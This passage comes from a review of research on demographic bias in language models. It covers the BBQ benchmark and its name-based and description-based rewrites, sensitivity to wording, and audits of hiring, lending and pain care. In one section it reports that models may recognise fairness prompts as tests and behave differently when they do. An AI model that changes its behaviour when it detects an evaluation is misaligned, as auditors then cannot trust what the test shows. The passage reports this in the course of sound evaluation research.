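The effect of model age is harder to assess because the studies that used newer models also changed the group, the language or the task. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, GPT-2 produced mostly negative adjectives in response to labels and GPT-4 produced only positive ones, but both produced negative adjectives in response to AAVE. Törnberg's 2026 results show that newer models still have the dialect penalty. Bias also varied with model size. Bui and colleagues found that the larger model in a family usually showed more bias with both labels and dialect, whereas in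 Hofmann and colleagues' study larger models showed more bias with dialect but less with labels.

A model's settings can matter as much as its age. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' word association test on 15 stereotypes. They ran it with and without reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

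| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. The Claude row compares the same model with and without reasoning, and its bias fell by more than two thirds. An auditor comparing indirect and direct tests of the same model could find a large or small discrepancy, depending on whether reasoning was on. Oldenhof and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum, so their label effect might also change with this setting.

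Language is the least tested of the possible explanations. In the English studies that compared labels with dialect, the label named a race. In the German study it named a dialect, and in the Dutch one it named a language variety and an ethnic background together. These studies therefore can't separate the effect of working in German or Dutch from the effect of naming a different kind of group.

An experiment in English could begin to separate the two explanations by presenting the same writer as Black, as someone who writes in AAVE, or through a text in AAVE. If only a mention of race restrains the model, the second description should produce more bias than the first, as naming Alemannic did in German. If any direct mention of the group restrains it, both descriptions should produce less bias than the text. The experiment would need to measure advice or decisions as well as adjectives, and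 present one writer per prompt.

### No general rule, but a narrower one

Neither stated labels nor indirect cues consistently show more bias. Labels produced more bias than text in most of the German decisions, more than names in the advice study and in Sun and colleagues' word pairings, and more than AAVE in one model's refusals. Text produced more bias than labels in Hofmann and colleagues' adjectives and in a minority of the German comparisons.

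The evidence better supports a narrower claim. When a task invites an openly negative judgement of Black Americans, models trained with human feedback judge people less harshly if the prompt calls them Black than if it shows them using AAVE. The direct evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, and covers one kind of outcome. It still gives an auditor good reason not to accept a finding of no bias from labels alone, though labels are still worth testing because they may be the only cue that shows a gap on another outcome.

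## Bias benchmarks rewritten with names and cultural descriptions

The choice between labels and indirect cues also affects scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. *BBQ* (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering; Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) mostly identifies people by a stated label, such as "Muslim" or "78-year-old". Later researchers replaced those labels with names or with descriptions of what people do. Names lowered the bias scores of every model tested, while descriptions raised those of most models, in some cases from near zero to a third of the maximum.

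### How BBQ scores a model

BBQ contains 58,492 questions built from 325 templates, covering nine attributes such as age, religion, nationality and race. In one nationality item, an estate agent is selling two homes, one that belonged to an Indian family and one to an Iraqi family. The question is "Which home is hard to sell because it smells?", and the model can choose the Indian home, the Iraqi home or "unknown". This is an ambiguous context, meaning the text doesn't contain the answer, so only "unknown" is correct. Each item also has a disambiguated version, with extra text that supplies the answer, to test whether a stereotype can override stated facts.

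Every question is paired with its opposite, such as "Who is bad at math?" with "Who is good at math?". Without the second question, a model that always chose the girl would seem to show the stereotype that girls are bad at math.

For a set of answers, let *b* be the number that fit the stereotype, *a* the number that go against it, and *u* the number of "unknown" answers. In disambiguated contexts, Parrish and colleagues' bias score is

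2*b* / (*a* + *b*) − 1 = (*b* − *a*) / (*a* + *b*)

In ambiguous contexts, they multiply this by the share of wrong answers, (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *u*), which simplifies to

ambiguous bias score = (*b* − *a*) / (*a* + *b* + *u*)

Suppose a model is asked 100 ambiguous questions. It answers "unknown" to 80, gives the stereotyped answer to 15 and goes against the stereotype on 5. Its score is (15 − 5) / 100, or 0.10. A score of 1 would mean every answer fits the stereotype.

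The bias score can fall because the model abstains more often or because its guesses split more evenly. Only abstaining makes its answers more accurate. Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero does not prove that a model is unbiased, since most attributes have only 25 templates.

The benchmark's original results already suggested that the choice of cue affects measured bias. Some templates for the race and gender questions use names, and two of the models tested relied on gender stereotypes more when choosing between names such as Robert than between labels such as "man". One of those models also gave different answers for "Black" and "African American".

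### One item, three cues

*Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025) replaced BBQ's nationality labels with first names. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues) called the people "Person A" and "Person B" and described each by a habit, possession or physical trait associated with a group.

| Cue | How the item identifies the two families | Answer choices |
|---|---|---|
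| Stated label (BBQ) | An Indian family and an Iraqi family | The Indian home, the Iraqi home, unknown |
| Name (Pelosio and colleagues) | Santhosh's family and Hussein's family | Santhosh's home, Hussein's home, unknown |
| Practice (in the style of ImplicitBBQ) | Person A visits a temple, and Person B prays namaz, the Muslim daily prayers | Person A's home, Person B's home, unknown |

The last row is an illustration, not an item from ImplicitBBQ. It also changes the attribute from nationality to religion, because a temple visit suggests that someone is Hindu, not that they are Indian.

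### Names in place of nationalities

Pelosio and colleagues chose ten first names for each of 68 nationalities and made three versions of every nationality question, for a total of 9,240 prompts. The table shows their results for ambiguous contexts, where a model's accuracy is how often it answers "unknown".

| Model | "Unknown", label | "Unknown", name | Bias score, label | Bias score, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
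| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.2% | 85.7% | 0.102 | 0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet | 82.2% | 88.4% | 0.107 | 0.035 |
| Claude Haiku | 38.1% | 40.6% | 0.290 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.5% | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.9% | 85.2% | 0.057 | 0.027 |

The bias scores fell by 53% to 86%, but wrong answers fell by only 4% to 35%. The difference is clearest in Claude Haiku. Its two scores imply that with labels, it gave about 45 stereotyped answers per hundred questions and 16 that went against the stereotype. With names, it gave about 34 stereotyped answers and 25 that went against the stereotype. It guessed almost as often with names as with labels, but its guesses followed the stereotypes much less closely.

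That could mean that names provoke less stereotyping, or that Claude Haiku often failed to connect the name with the intended nationality. Pelosio and colleagues acknowledge that many names cross borders and that Mohammed is now among the most registered names in the United Kingdom. If a model does not recognize the nationality, it has no national stereotype to apply, and its guesses should split about evenly. Asking each model which nationality it infers from each name would help distinguish the two explanations.

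They conclude that names still carry enough information to trigger stereotypes. This is well supported for Claude Haiku, but the evidence for GPT-4o is weak. Its score with names was 0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across three runs that all used the same 25 templates. A different set of templates could easily move a score that small to zero or below.

### Practices in place of labels

Vedula and colleagues took 140 candidate descriptions from ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations, and asked 200 students which group each one suggested. They kept the 64 on which the students largely agreed, such as "has wrinkles" for old people and "wears Janeu" (a sacred thread) for Brahmins. Their benchmark, ImplicitBBQ, covers age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status. It leaves out race because none of the candidates for race passed this test.

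They tested eight models with downloadable weights and three closed ones. The table again gives results for ambiguous contexts.

| Model | "Unknown", explicit | "Unknown", description | Bias score, explicit | Bias score, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 83% | 22% | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 39% | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 19% | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 16% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
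| GPT-OSS-20B | 87% | 32% | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98% | 39% | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 19% | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88% | 29% | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 69% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 42% | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Vedula and colleagues found that the average bias score across the eight open models rose more than sixfold, from 0.05 on the explicit questions to 0.32 on the questions rewritten with descriptions. Almost all of the increase came from the models guessing more often. They gave wrong answers to 12% of the explicit questions and 73% of the rewritten ones. Dividing each bias score by the share of wrong answers gives 0.42 for the explicit questions and 0.43 for the rewritten ones, so the models' guesses were about as stereotyped as before. With names, by contrast, Claude Haiku guessed about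 as often as before, but its guesses were less stereotyped.

As a control, Vedula and colleagues replaced the cultural descriptions with irrelevant facts, such as "Person A has a blue pen". The open models then answered at least 93% of the ambiguous questions correctly, so neither the labels "Person A" and "Person B" nor the added sentence caused the extra guesses. The result also makes it unlikely that the models did well on the explicit questions only because they had memorized BBQ, which has been public since 2021.

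But a pen gives a model no reason to choose either person, whereas a description such as "is homeless" gives more information about someone than "poor" does. A model might treat that information as a clue meant to help answer the question. Vedula and colleagues removed items where a description bore directly on the answer, such as a question about walking speed paired with a description of how someone walks, but weaker connections remained. Instructing the models to avoid stereotypes and giving them five worked examples cut the average bias score to 0.05 and raised accuracy to 91%. This suggests that many of the original errors came from failing to identify "unknown" as the expected answer. On caste, however, the average bias score was still 0.19.

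The explicit and rewritten questions are also not exact pairs. Vedula and colleagues drew about 8,500 explicit questions from BBQ and from BharatBBQ, an Indian benchmark based on it, and built about 8,000 rewritten ones from 760 contexts. Some of the explicit questions used names, so the comparison is between descriptions and a mixture of labels and names. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the questions.

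#### Averages that hide reversals

When descriptions replaced explicit cues, GPT-5-mini's average bias score fell from 0.10 to 0.00 because positive and negative scores on different attributes cancelled out. Its score rose from 0.03 to 0.36 on region, but fell from 0.03 to −0.19 on religion and from 0.00 to −0.18 on gender. A negative score means that more of the guesses went against the stereotype than with it.

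To save money, Vedula and colleagues tested the closed models on only 600 questions. If that left about 50 questions for each attribute and type of cue, the margin of error on a score would be roughly 0.2 for a model that guesses as often as GPT-5-mini did. Chance would then be unlikely to explain the score on region, but it could explain the apparent reversals on religion and gender.

Vedula and colleagues also report that some open models overcorrect when a disambiguated question states a person's region. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, scored −0.50 on those questions but 0.02 when a description replaced the label. If the correct answers are evenly split between fitting and contradicting the stereotype, wrong answers alone can't explain the −0.50. That score would require errors on at least 25% of the region questions, which would keep the model's average accuracy over the six attributes below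 96%, but they report 97%. Either the model answered "unknown" more often when the stereotyped answer was correct, or the sample contained too few questions where the stereotyped answer was correct. The first would be a form of overcorrection, but the second would be a flaw in the sample, not evidence about the model.

### Changes of cue and changes of wording

A benchmark is fragile if its score changes when someone rewords an item without changing what it is meant to test. BBQ's scores depend on the cue, but part of that dependence may come from wording. For example, when Pelosio and colleagues changed "the Italian father" to "Paolo's father", they also moved the cue from the father to his child. To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers have to rephrase the question and keep the cue the same.

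An early study, *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam et al., 2023), tested seemingly harmless changes, such as paraphrases, to two older bias benchmarks, Winogender and BiasNLI. The changes altered both the amount of bias measured and how the models ranked.

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 200 statements that each link a group to a stereotype. It asked each model whether it agreed with each statement, using five questions with the same meaning. In 274 of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement (17.1%), the model did not give the same answer to all five questions.

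Some of those changes would have happened without any change in wording. When Gan and colleagues ran an identical prompt three times, the answer changed in 6.3% of cases, even with the models set to minimize randomness. This rate is the noise floor. With three different wordings, which give an answer the same number of chances to change, the answer changed in 10.5% of cases. Wording therefore added about 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 7.5. The 17.1% figure overstates the effect of wording because it includes the noise and allows five chances for a change instead of three.

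The overall share of stereotyped answers varied across the five wordings by 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B and by 14 points for LLaMA-3 70B, with the other models in between. The models' ranking was mostly stable, although one wording reversed the order of 14% of model pairs.

These ranges are only roughly comparable with the results from the rewritten versions of BBQ, because the scales differ. In ImplicitBBQ, descriptions raised the open models' scores by 0.22 to 0.34, or 22 to 34 points per hundred questions, which is more than any of the wording effects. Names lowered the nationality scores by 3 to 20 points, and only Claude Haiku's fell by more than 14. Incidental wording changes could explain most of the other decreases, although they would have to shift all the models' scores in the same direction. Testing a paraphrase that keeps the nationality label would show how much of each decrease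 is due to the names.

#### Changing the type of task

Gan and colleagues also put the 200 statements into four task formats modelled on existing benchmarks, including BBQ. Nine of the 28 pairs of models changed order between at least two formats. In five of those pairs, the confidence intervals lay on opposite sides of zero, which is good evidence of a real reversal. The other four could be near-ties. A manual check found serious flaws in 17 of 200 converted items, but all nine reversals remained with those items removed.

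The right format depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A model can choose a stereotyped answer without endorsing the stereotype. When Gan and colleagues asked for an explanation along with each answer, 31% of the responses combined a stereotyped choice with an explanation that other models judged not to endorse the stereotype. A test that forces a choice and a test that analyses explanations could therefore score the same response differently.

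Testing more wordings need not require more answers. With 200 answers per model, scores from a single template differed by an average of 10.6 points from the average over all 360 templates suitable for the comparison. Spreading 200 answers at random over the templates and statements reduced this error to 1.9 points. If all the answers share one template, they also share whatever distortion it introduces, and asking more questions does not remove it. The same applies to the cues that identify a group. Every template in *BiAxisBias* uses the same statements about the same groups, so averaging over templates would not reveal an effect of how a statement identifies its group.

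Nobody can check a test for this kind of fragility without knowing which terms it uses. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reviewed bias tests in 2023 and found that most gave no reason for their choice of demographic terms, and 20% did not list the terms. One paper represented religion with "Jihad" and "Holy Trinity", two terms borrowed from an earlier test, although their connotations are very different. The review predates most of the studies that compare cues, and some newer tests include this comparison. For example, *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a system that writes questions naming a group and can then produce versions that instead imply the group through first names or other stereotyped traits.

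### What a pass on a company's test supports

OpenAI's main published study of bias towards users, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), relies on names. It took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies for users with different first names. GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies, without being shown which name each reply was for, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. To allow for chance differences, the study subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, much as BBQ's score does.

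On a random sample of English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to write a story, but it stayed below 1% for every other model on every task. The quality of the replies did not differ significantly by gender or race.

Even with the same names, the result depended on where ChatGPT stored them. Stereotype rates for GPT-4o mini were about twice as high when the name came from Memory, which retains facts from earlier chats, as when it came from Custom Instructions, a profile the user writes. The two sets of rates still correlated at 0.94 across 66 tasks, so correlation alone would again have missed a large difference in size. The prompt that introduces Custom Instructions may explain part of the gap, since it says the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests.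 OpenAI published that prompt so others could repeat the test, but outsiders cannot fully reproduce Memory through OpenAI's API. A researcher who follows the published method would therefore probably measure the lower rate.

The study found that, for those six models, a stored first name rarely changed the first reply in a way that GPT-4o rated as a harmful gender stereotype. The evidence on race is weaker because GPT-4o's ratings agreed less well with people's. The correlation between the two was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons between Black and White names, and 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names.

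Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect bias related to how people write or what they write about. The researchers varied the name attached to each message but kept the wording its real author had typed. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, but it always had the user's writing. A low rate in this study is therefore compatible with the large penalties for AAVE that other researchers have measured.

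A pass on BBQ supports the conclusion that a model usually declines to guess about labelled people when the text gives no basis for an answer. One bias statement accompanying a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, names accuracy in BBQ's ambiguous contexts as its metric. It reports the worst result for age, with an accuracy of 0.75 and a bias score of −0.56. Parrish and colleagues' formula for ambiguous contexts adjusts the bias score for accuracy, so a model with that accuracy can't score below −0.25. The reported score must therefore be unadjusted, and the adjusted score would be −0.14. A reader who compared −0.56 with another model's adjusted score would greatly overestimate the difference between the two models.

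A high score on other safety tests is not evidence that a model treats demographic groups equally. For example, the model-safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of harmful requests, protections for users under 18, actions taken by agents, and images, but those tests do not compare answers across demographic groups.

A developer also cannot test every use of a general-purpose model in advance. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness depends on context, and they consider the obligations of both the companies that provide such systems and the organizations that deploy them. A clinic that gives a model patients' own messages, for example, would learn little about how the model is likely to treat AAVE speakers from knowing that it passed BBQ or OpenAI's name test. The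 clinic would need to vary the dialect of the messages and compare the model's advice.

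## Audits that found no disparity in hiring, lending, triage and pain care

Two audits from autumn 2026 looked for demographic gaps in models' decisions and found almost none. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used names to indicate demographic groups in hiring, lending and medical triage. Young and Matthews used names and stated labels in pain care. An audit can also find no gap because it is too weak to detect one, so the value of both audits depends on how large a disparity they could have missed.

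### Earlier hiring audits disagreed

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of their application, without specifying it. They changed the applicant's first name and counted acceptances. Acceptance rates for the most and least favoured groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men's names usually did worst, but the group that did best varied.

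Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 two tasks. In one, the model picked a candidate from a list of names. In the other, it proposed a salary for one candidate at a time after reading a biography. With the yes-or-no audit by Gao and colleagues, that makes four tests of gender bias in GPT-3.5:

| Audit | Task | Gender that GPT-3.5 favoured |
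|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Write an acceptance or rejection email | Women, by an average of 2.3 points |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Choose one of eight names | Women, with White women's names chosen most often in 28 of 40 occupations |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Propose a salary for one candidate | Men, in most occupations with a significant gap |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer "yes" or "no" to one candidate | Men, by 1.9 points |

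These tests differ in the names, job materials, task and number of candidates per prompt, and possibly in the version of GPT-3.5. Comparing them can't show which difference changed the result. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women, so the choice of model is another difference.

To isolate the effect of question format, Lukk (2026) changed only the format in *FairFund-Bench*, which gave 14 models appeals for financial help. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher. When the models ranked several appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than White claimants, and Black claimants placed the same as White claimants. The change in format therefore reversed the gap for Asian names, although both gaps were small.

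### The same test in three other fields

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and triage. They took 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases from AgentFairBench, a public benchmark, and gave each one 40 different full names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four. The study took 40,726 requests.

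In the most important ranking prompts, the four applications differed in quality as well as name. Each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list. An auditor can therefore estimate the effect of race across many prompts, even though no single prompt looks like a test of bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 contrasts, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's, in each combination of three fields and three formats. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about two *p*-values below 0.05, so they corrected for the number of tests. None of the contrasts remained significant. The table gives the published estimates for Black names compared with White ones, with positive numbers favouring Black applicants.

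| Field and format | Gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 points | +0.016 to +0.074 |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 points | −0.015 to +0.021 |
| Hiring, yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Hiring, ranking | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |

Vohra and Ravikiran's main test, fixed before they collected data, was whether the hiring gap for Black names reversed between rating and ranking. The gap differed by 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. They acknowledge that a reversal of the size Lukk found would fit inside that interval, so this test can't rule one out.

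The lending result is also closer to statistical significance than "none of 36" suggests. Its interval implies a *p*-value of about 0.002, and if only one of the 36 *p*-values is small, it must be below about 0.0014 to survive the correction. The first two rows can reasonably be read as a slight advantage for Black names in ratings, a possibility Vohra and Ravikiran mention.

Averaging over five models can hide a gap in one of them. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, which is also in this panel, gave Black-named candidates a "yes" 1.04 points more often. If the other four models had no gap, the average would be 0.2 points, at the edge of the interval in the table. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared four models' scores for the same résumés across ten groups of first names. It found no significant differences between groups in three models and 29 in the fourth,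 Nemotron-3-Ultra.

### What the equivalence tests exclude

A non-significant result doesn't show that a gap is absent or small, but an equivalence test can show that it is small. The auditor chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap falls between minus the margin and plus the margin.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their equivalence margins from Lukk's results, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The 90% interval for the gap in hiring ratings runs from about 0.01 to 0.084, which is within the margin, so the gap counts as equivalent to zero. But the interval is also entirely above zero, so there may still be a small real gap.

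Lukk's estimate of 0.09 has an interval from 0.05 to 0.14, and the two estimates are only about 1.3 standard errors apart. The result therefore does not show that the rating advantage is weaker in hiring than in charitable aid.

The first ranking sample was too small to pass the equivalence test. After seeing that result, Vohra and Ravikiran ran 600 more hiring prompts, which reduced the estimate to +0.008 positions. Its 90% interval is roughly −0.036 to +0.052, inside the margin of 0.067. Positive values favor Black applicants, so the largest penalty the interval allows is about 0.036 positions, not 0.052 as they report, and the evidence against a penalty is stronger than they describe.

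However, the margin is based on the penalty Lukk found for Asian names, while the larger sample's published result is for Black names, for which Lukk found no ranking penalty. The test therefore rules out a penalty for Black applicants as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants, but doesn't show whether models penalise Asian applicants when ranking résumés.

Vohra and Ravikiran did not enlarge the ranking samples for lending and triage. Those samples could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of 0.067 could easily exist undetected in either field.

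### Planting a known disparity

Another check is to plant a disparity of known size in the data and see whether the analysis finds it, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to +0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to +0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | +0.14 to +0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | +0.33 to +0.62 |

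The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities. Its estimates for the two smaller ones were close to the correct size but not distinguishable from zero, and the disputed disparities are of that smaller size.

Planting a disparity in the rankings tests whether the statistical analysis can detect one, but the test would succeed even if the models had ignored the names. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't measure how often the models inferred race from a name, and they acknowledge that weak recognition could have reduced the gaps.

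They also reran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Both effects were in the published direction, but neither differed significantly from zero. The aid appeals may produce a reversal that job applications don't, or the reversal may have been partly chance.

### List position and other effects of the audit

The first applicant on a list ranked 0.11 positions higher than the same applicant would have ranked elsewhere on it (interval 0.03 to 0.18). An audit that always listed the White applicant first would therefore find a gap of about 0.11 even if the model ignored names, which is larger than the disputed gap of 0.067. Balancing the order removes this distortion. The position effect was 0.094 standard deviations and the largest demographic effect was 0.049, but the difference between them is within the margin of error.

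A flaw in one of the study's checks produced a much larger false gap. Vohra and Ravikiran tested different wordings of the instructions on a subset of the résumés, and their schedule happened to pair Black names with weaker résumés. Under the original wording, the résumés with Black names averaged 2.96 and those with White names averaged 3.39. One of the new wordings then appeared to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points, but the effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same résumés under both wordings.

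When Lukk's appeals differed only in the claimants' names, the typical model split the money equally every time. Lukk suggested that models may recognise such prompts as bias tests and behave accordingly. Vohra and Ravikiran's models likewise gave equal ranks to every set of identical applications with names of different races, but they did the same in a control where the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Equal treatment of identical applications is therefore not specific to race. The models may still have recognised the prompts as tests, because they described both kinds as fairness tests 89% of the time.

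### Pain cases under labels and names

Young and Matthews's audit adds a second family of cues. It began with four models and six short emergency cases, and grew to 24 configurations of 17 models, each configuration being a model with particular settings, such as reasoning on or off. Seventeen of these configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a set of pain cases written by a clinician. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment. In Q-Pain, they decided whether to offer an opioid and at what dose.

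Young and Matthews compared seven other identities with a White man, using both labels and names to signal identity, which gave 1,386 comparisons. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

The total of 1,386 comparisons overstates how many chances there were to find a gap, because 672 of them used the six emergency cases. Young and Matthews treated the case as the unit of analysis, and with six cases the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/64, or 0.031. In practice, none of those 672 comparisons could have remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The evidence on whether there was a gap therefore comes from the other 714 comparisons, which used Q-Pain.

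When they corrected only within each configuration, cue and outcome, six Q-Pain differences remained significant. All six came from labels and favoured Black patients. Four were pain ratings 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than the White man's. The other two were in how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered an opioid, which was 84% of the time for White men and 94% for Black men, with a similar gap for Black women. Whether more opioids means better care depends on the case, but a team auditing only that configuration would have reported a disparity.

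### The noise floor and the random seed

Gan and colleagues found that models sometimes change their answer when an identical prompt runs again. Young and Matthews measured how often this happened in every configuration. On the Q-Pain cases with labels, Ministral-3 14B changed its pain rating in 50.5% of pairs of identical prompts. When the two prompts differed in the patient's identity, the rating changed in 50.4% of pairs. Without the first figure, the second could look like evidence of severe bias.

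Using the same random seed for both prompts can remove much of this noise. With a shared seed, Ministral-3's rating changed in only 10.1% of pairs. But two of the models did not accept a seed, and sharing one brought no benefit in 11 of the other 22 configurations, including all those with reasoning on. One changed word early in a long chain of reasoning may alter everything after it.

The noise floor shows how many changed answers to expect without any bias, but a result at the floor is not evidence of equal treatment. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the reason in *Instability Floors*. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be a model's chances of answering "yes" for two identities on the same case. Two independent answers for the first identity differ with probability *f*₁ = 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁), which is its noise floor, and *f*₂ is the floor for the second. The expected share of changed answers between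 the two identities is

flip rate = ½(*f*₁ + *f*₂) + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If a model answers "yes" for one patient 50% of the time and for another 40% of the time, two runs on the same patient will disagree 50% of the time for the first and 48% for the second, so the average floor is 49%. The flip rate between the two patients is 50%. The 10-point disparity raises the flip rate only one point above the floor because random changes in both directions hide most of the effect.

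DeepSeek's opioid offers with reasoning on illustrate this in real data. Across all identities, the model's flip rate on different seeds was 8.1%, compared with a floor of 7.0%. Anyone looking only at those two figures would probably have missed the 10-point gap for Black patients. An auditor also has to compare the average answers, because they preserve the direction of each change.

Auditors also have to measure the floor, the rate at which decisions change when the same case is rerun, on the system they are auditing. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical agent ten times on unchanged cases, its decisions about escalation to intensive care differed in 2.2% of pairs of runs, and its decisions about advising caution with controlled drugs differed in 17.9%. The average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models.

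### How small a gap the pain audit rules out

Young and Matthews ran equivalence tests with several margins. The table gives the results for the 238 Q-Pain comparisons on each outcome.

| Outcome | Margin | Comparisons equivalent to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 1 point | 238 |
| Pain rating | 0.25 points | 237 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 |
| Opioid offered | 5 percentage points | 170 |
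| High dose | 10 percentage points | 222 |
| High dose | 5 percentage points | 118 |

The result for pain ratings is stronger. A change of about two points on this scale matters clinically, and the audit rules out gaps of about a quarter of a point or more in all but one comparison.

The opioid results are much less precise. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, a gap only slightly wider than the 10-point margin. The margin would have to be about 16 points to cover every comparison, and on the six emergency cases the data could not rule out gaps of about 20 points. Also, 9 of the 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so no other group could receive one much more often.

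Precise equivalence can also be uninformative if the model's answer could hardly have changed. In Young and Matthews's pilot, the cases stated the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time, so their gaps were zero even though they were not assessing pain. They removed the ratings from the main study, but Llama 3.2 3B still gave each emergency case one fixed rating regardless of the patient. Its equal ratings on those cases are therefore also weak evidence of fairness.

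The choice of model and how it was run affected the recommended treatment more than the patient's identity did. One model recommended the high dose for white men in 6% of its answers, and another did in 93%. A 16-bit copy of Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed 4-bit copy, although the two also ran on different software. Finding no gap between groups in one configuration is therefore weak evidence that there is none in another.

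### Labels against names

Young and Matthews did not find the bias against Black and Hispanic patients that they expected names to expose and labels to hide. With labels, the average pain rating was higher for Black patients than for White patients in 15 of the 17 Q-Pain configurations, with a median gap of 0.03 points. With names, it was higher in 12, with a median gap of 0.02 points.

Labels and names sometimes produced more similar results than the significance tests suggest. DeepSeek with reasoning off rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than White men's with labels and 0.140 points higher with names, but only the first gap was significant. The estimate for names was noisier, perhaps because it compared different pairs of names across the cases. DeepSeek's opioid offers with reasoning on did differ between the two cues. The largest gap for any identity was 10.3 points with labels.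 With names it was 5.0 points, for Asian women, who received fewer offers.

This fits Weeber and colleagues' results on medical advice, where labelling a user as Black also led models to recommend more care, but names had little effect.

On the emergency cases, Gemma 3 12B rated pain an average of 0.133 points higher for the other seven identities than for Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than for Todd Walsh, the other White man. If Young and Matthews had used only Greg Baker to represent White men, they might have concluded that the model rates White men's pain lower than everyone else's. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it could be due to chance.

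### Does agreement on "no gap" count as convergence?

By Campbell and Fiske's standard, agreement between labels and names is better evidence than agreement between two lists of names. But two cues can also agree in showing no gap because one of them has little effect on the model. Before counting the agreement as convergence, an auditor needs to know that each cue could have produced a gap.

Tonneau and colleagues' recognition tests suggest that labels meet this condition for most models, but that names meet it much less reliably. Q-Pain's names come from Tzioumis's list, and GPT-5.2 classified only 11.9% of users with Black names from that list as Black.

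A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model takes a share *r* of Black-named patients to be Black, rates those patients differently by *d* points, and treats everyone else alike. The gap with names is then

observed gap = *r* × *d*

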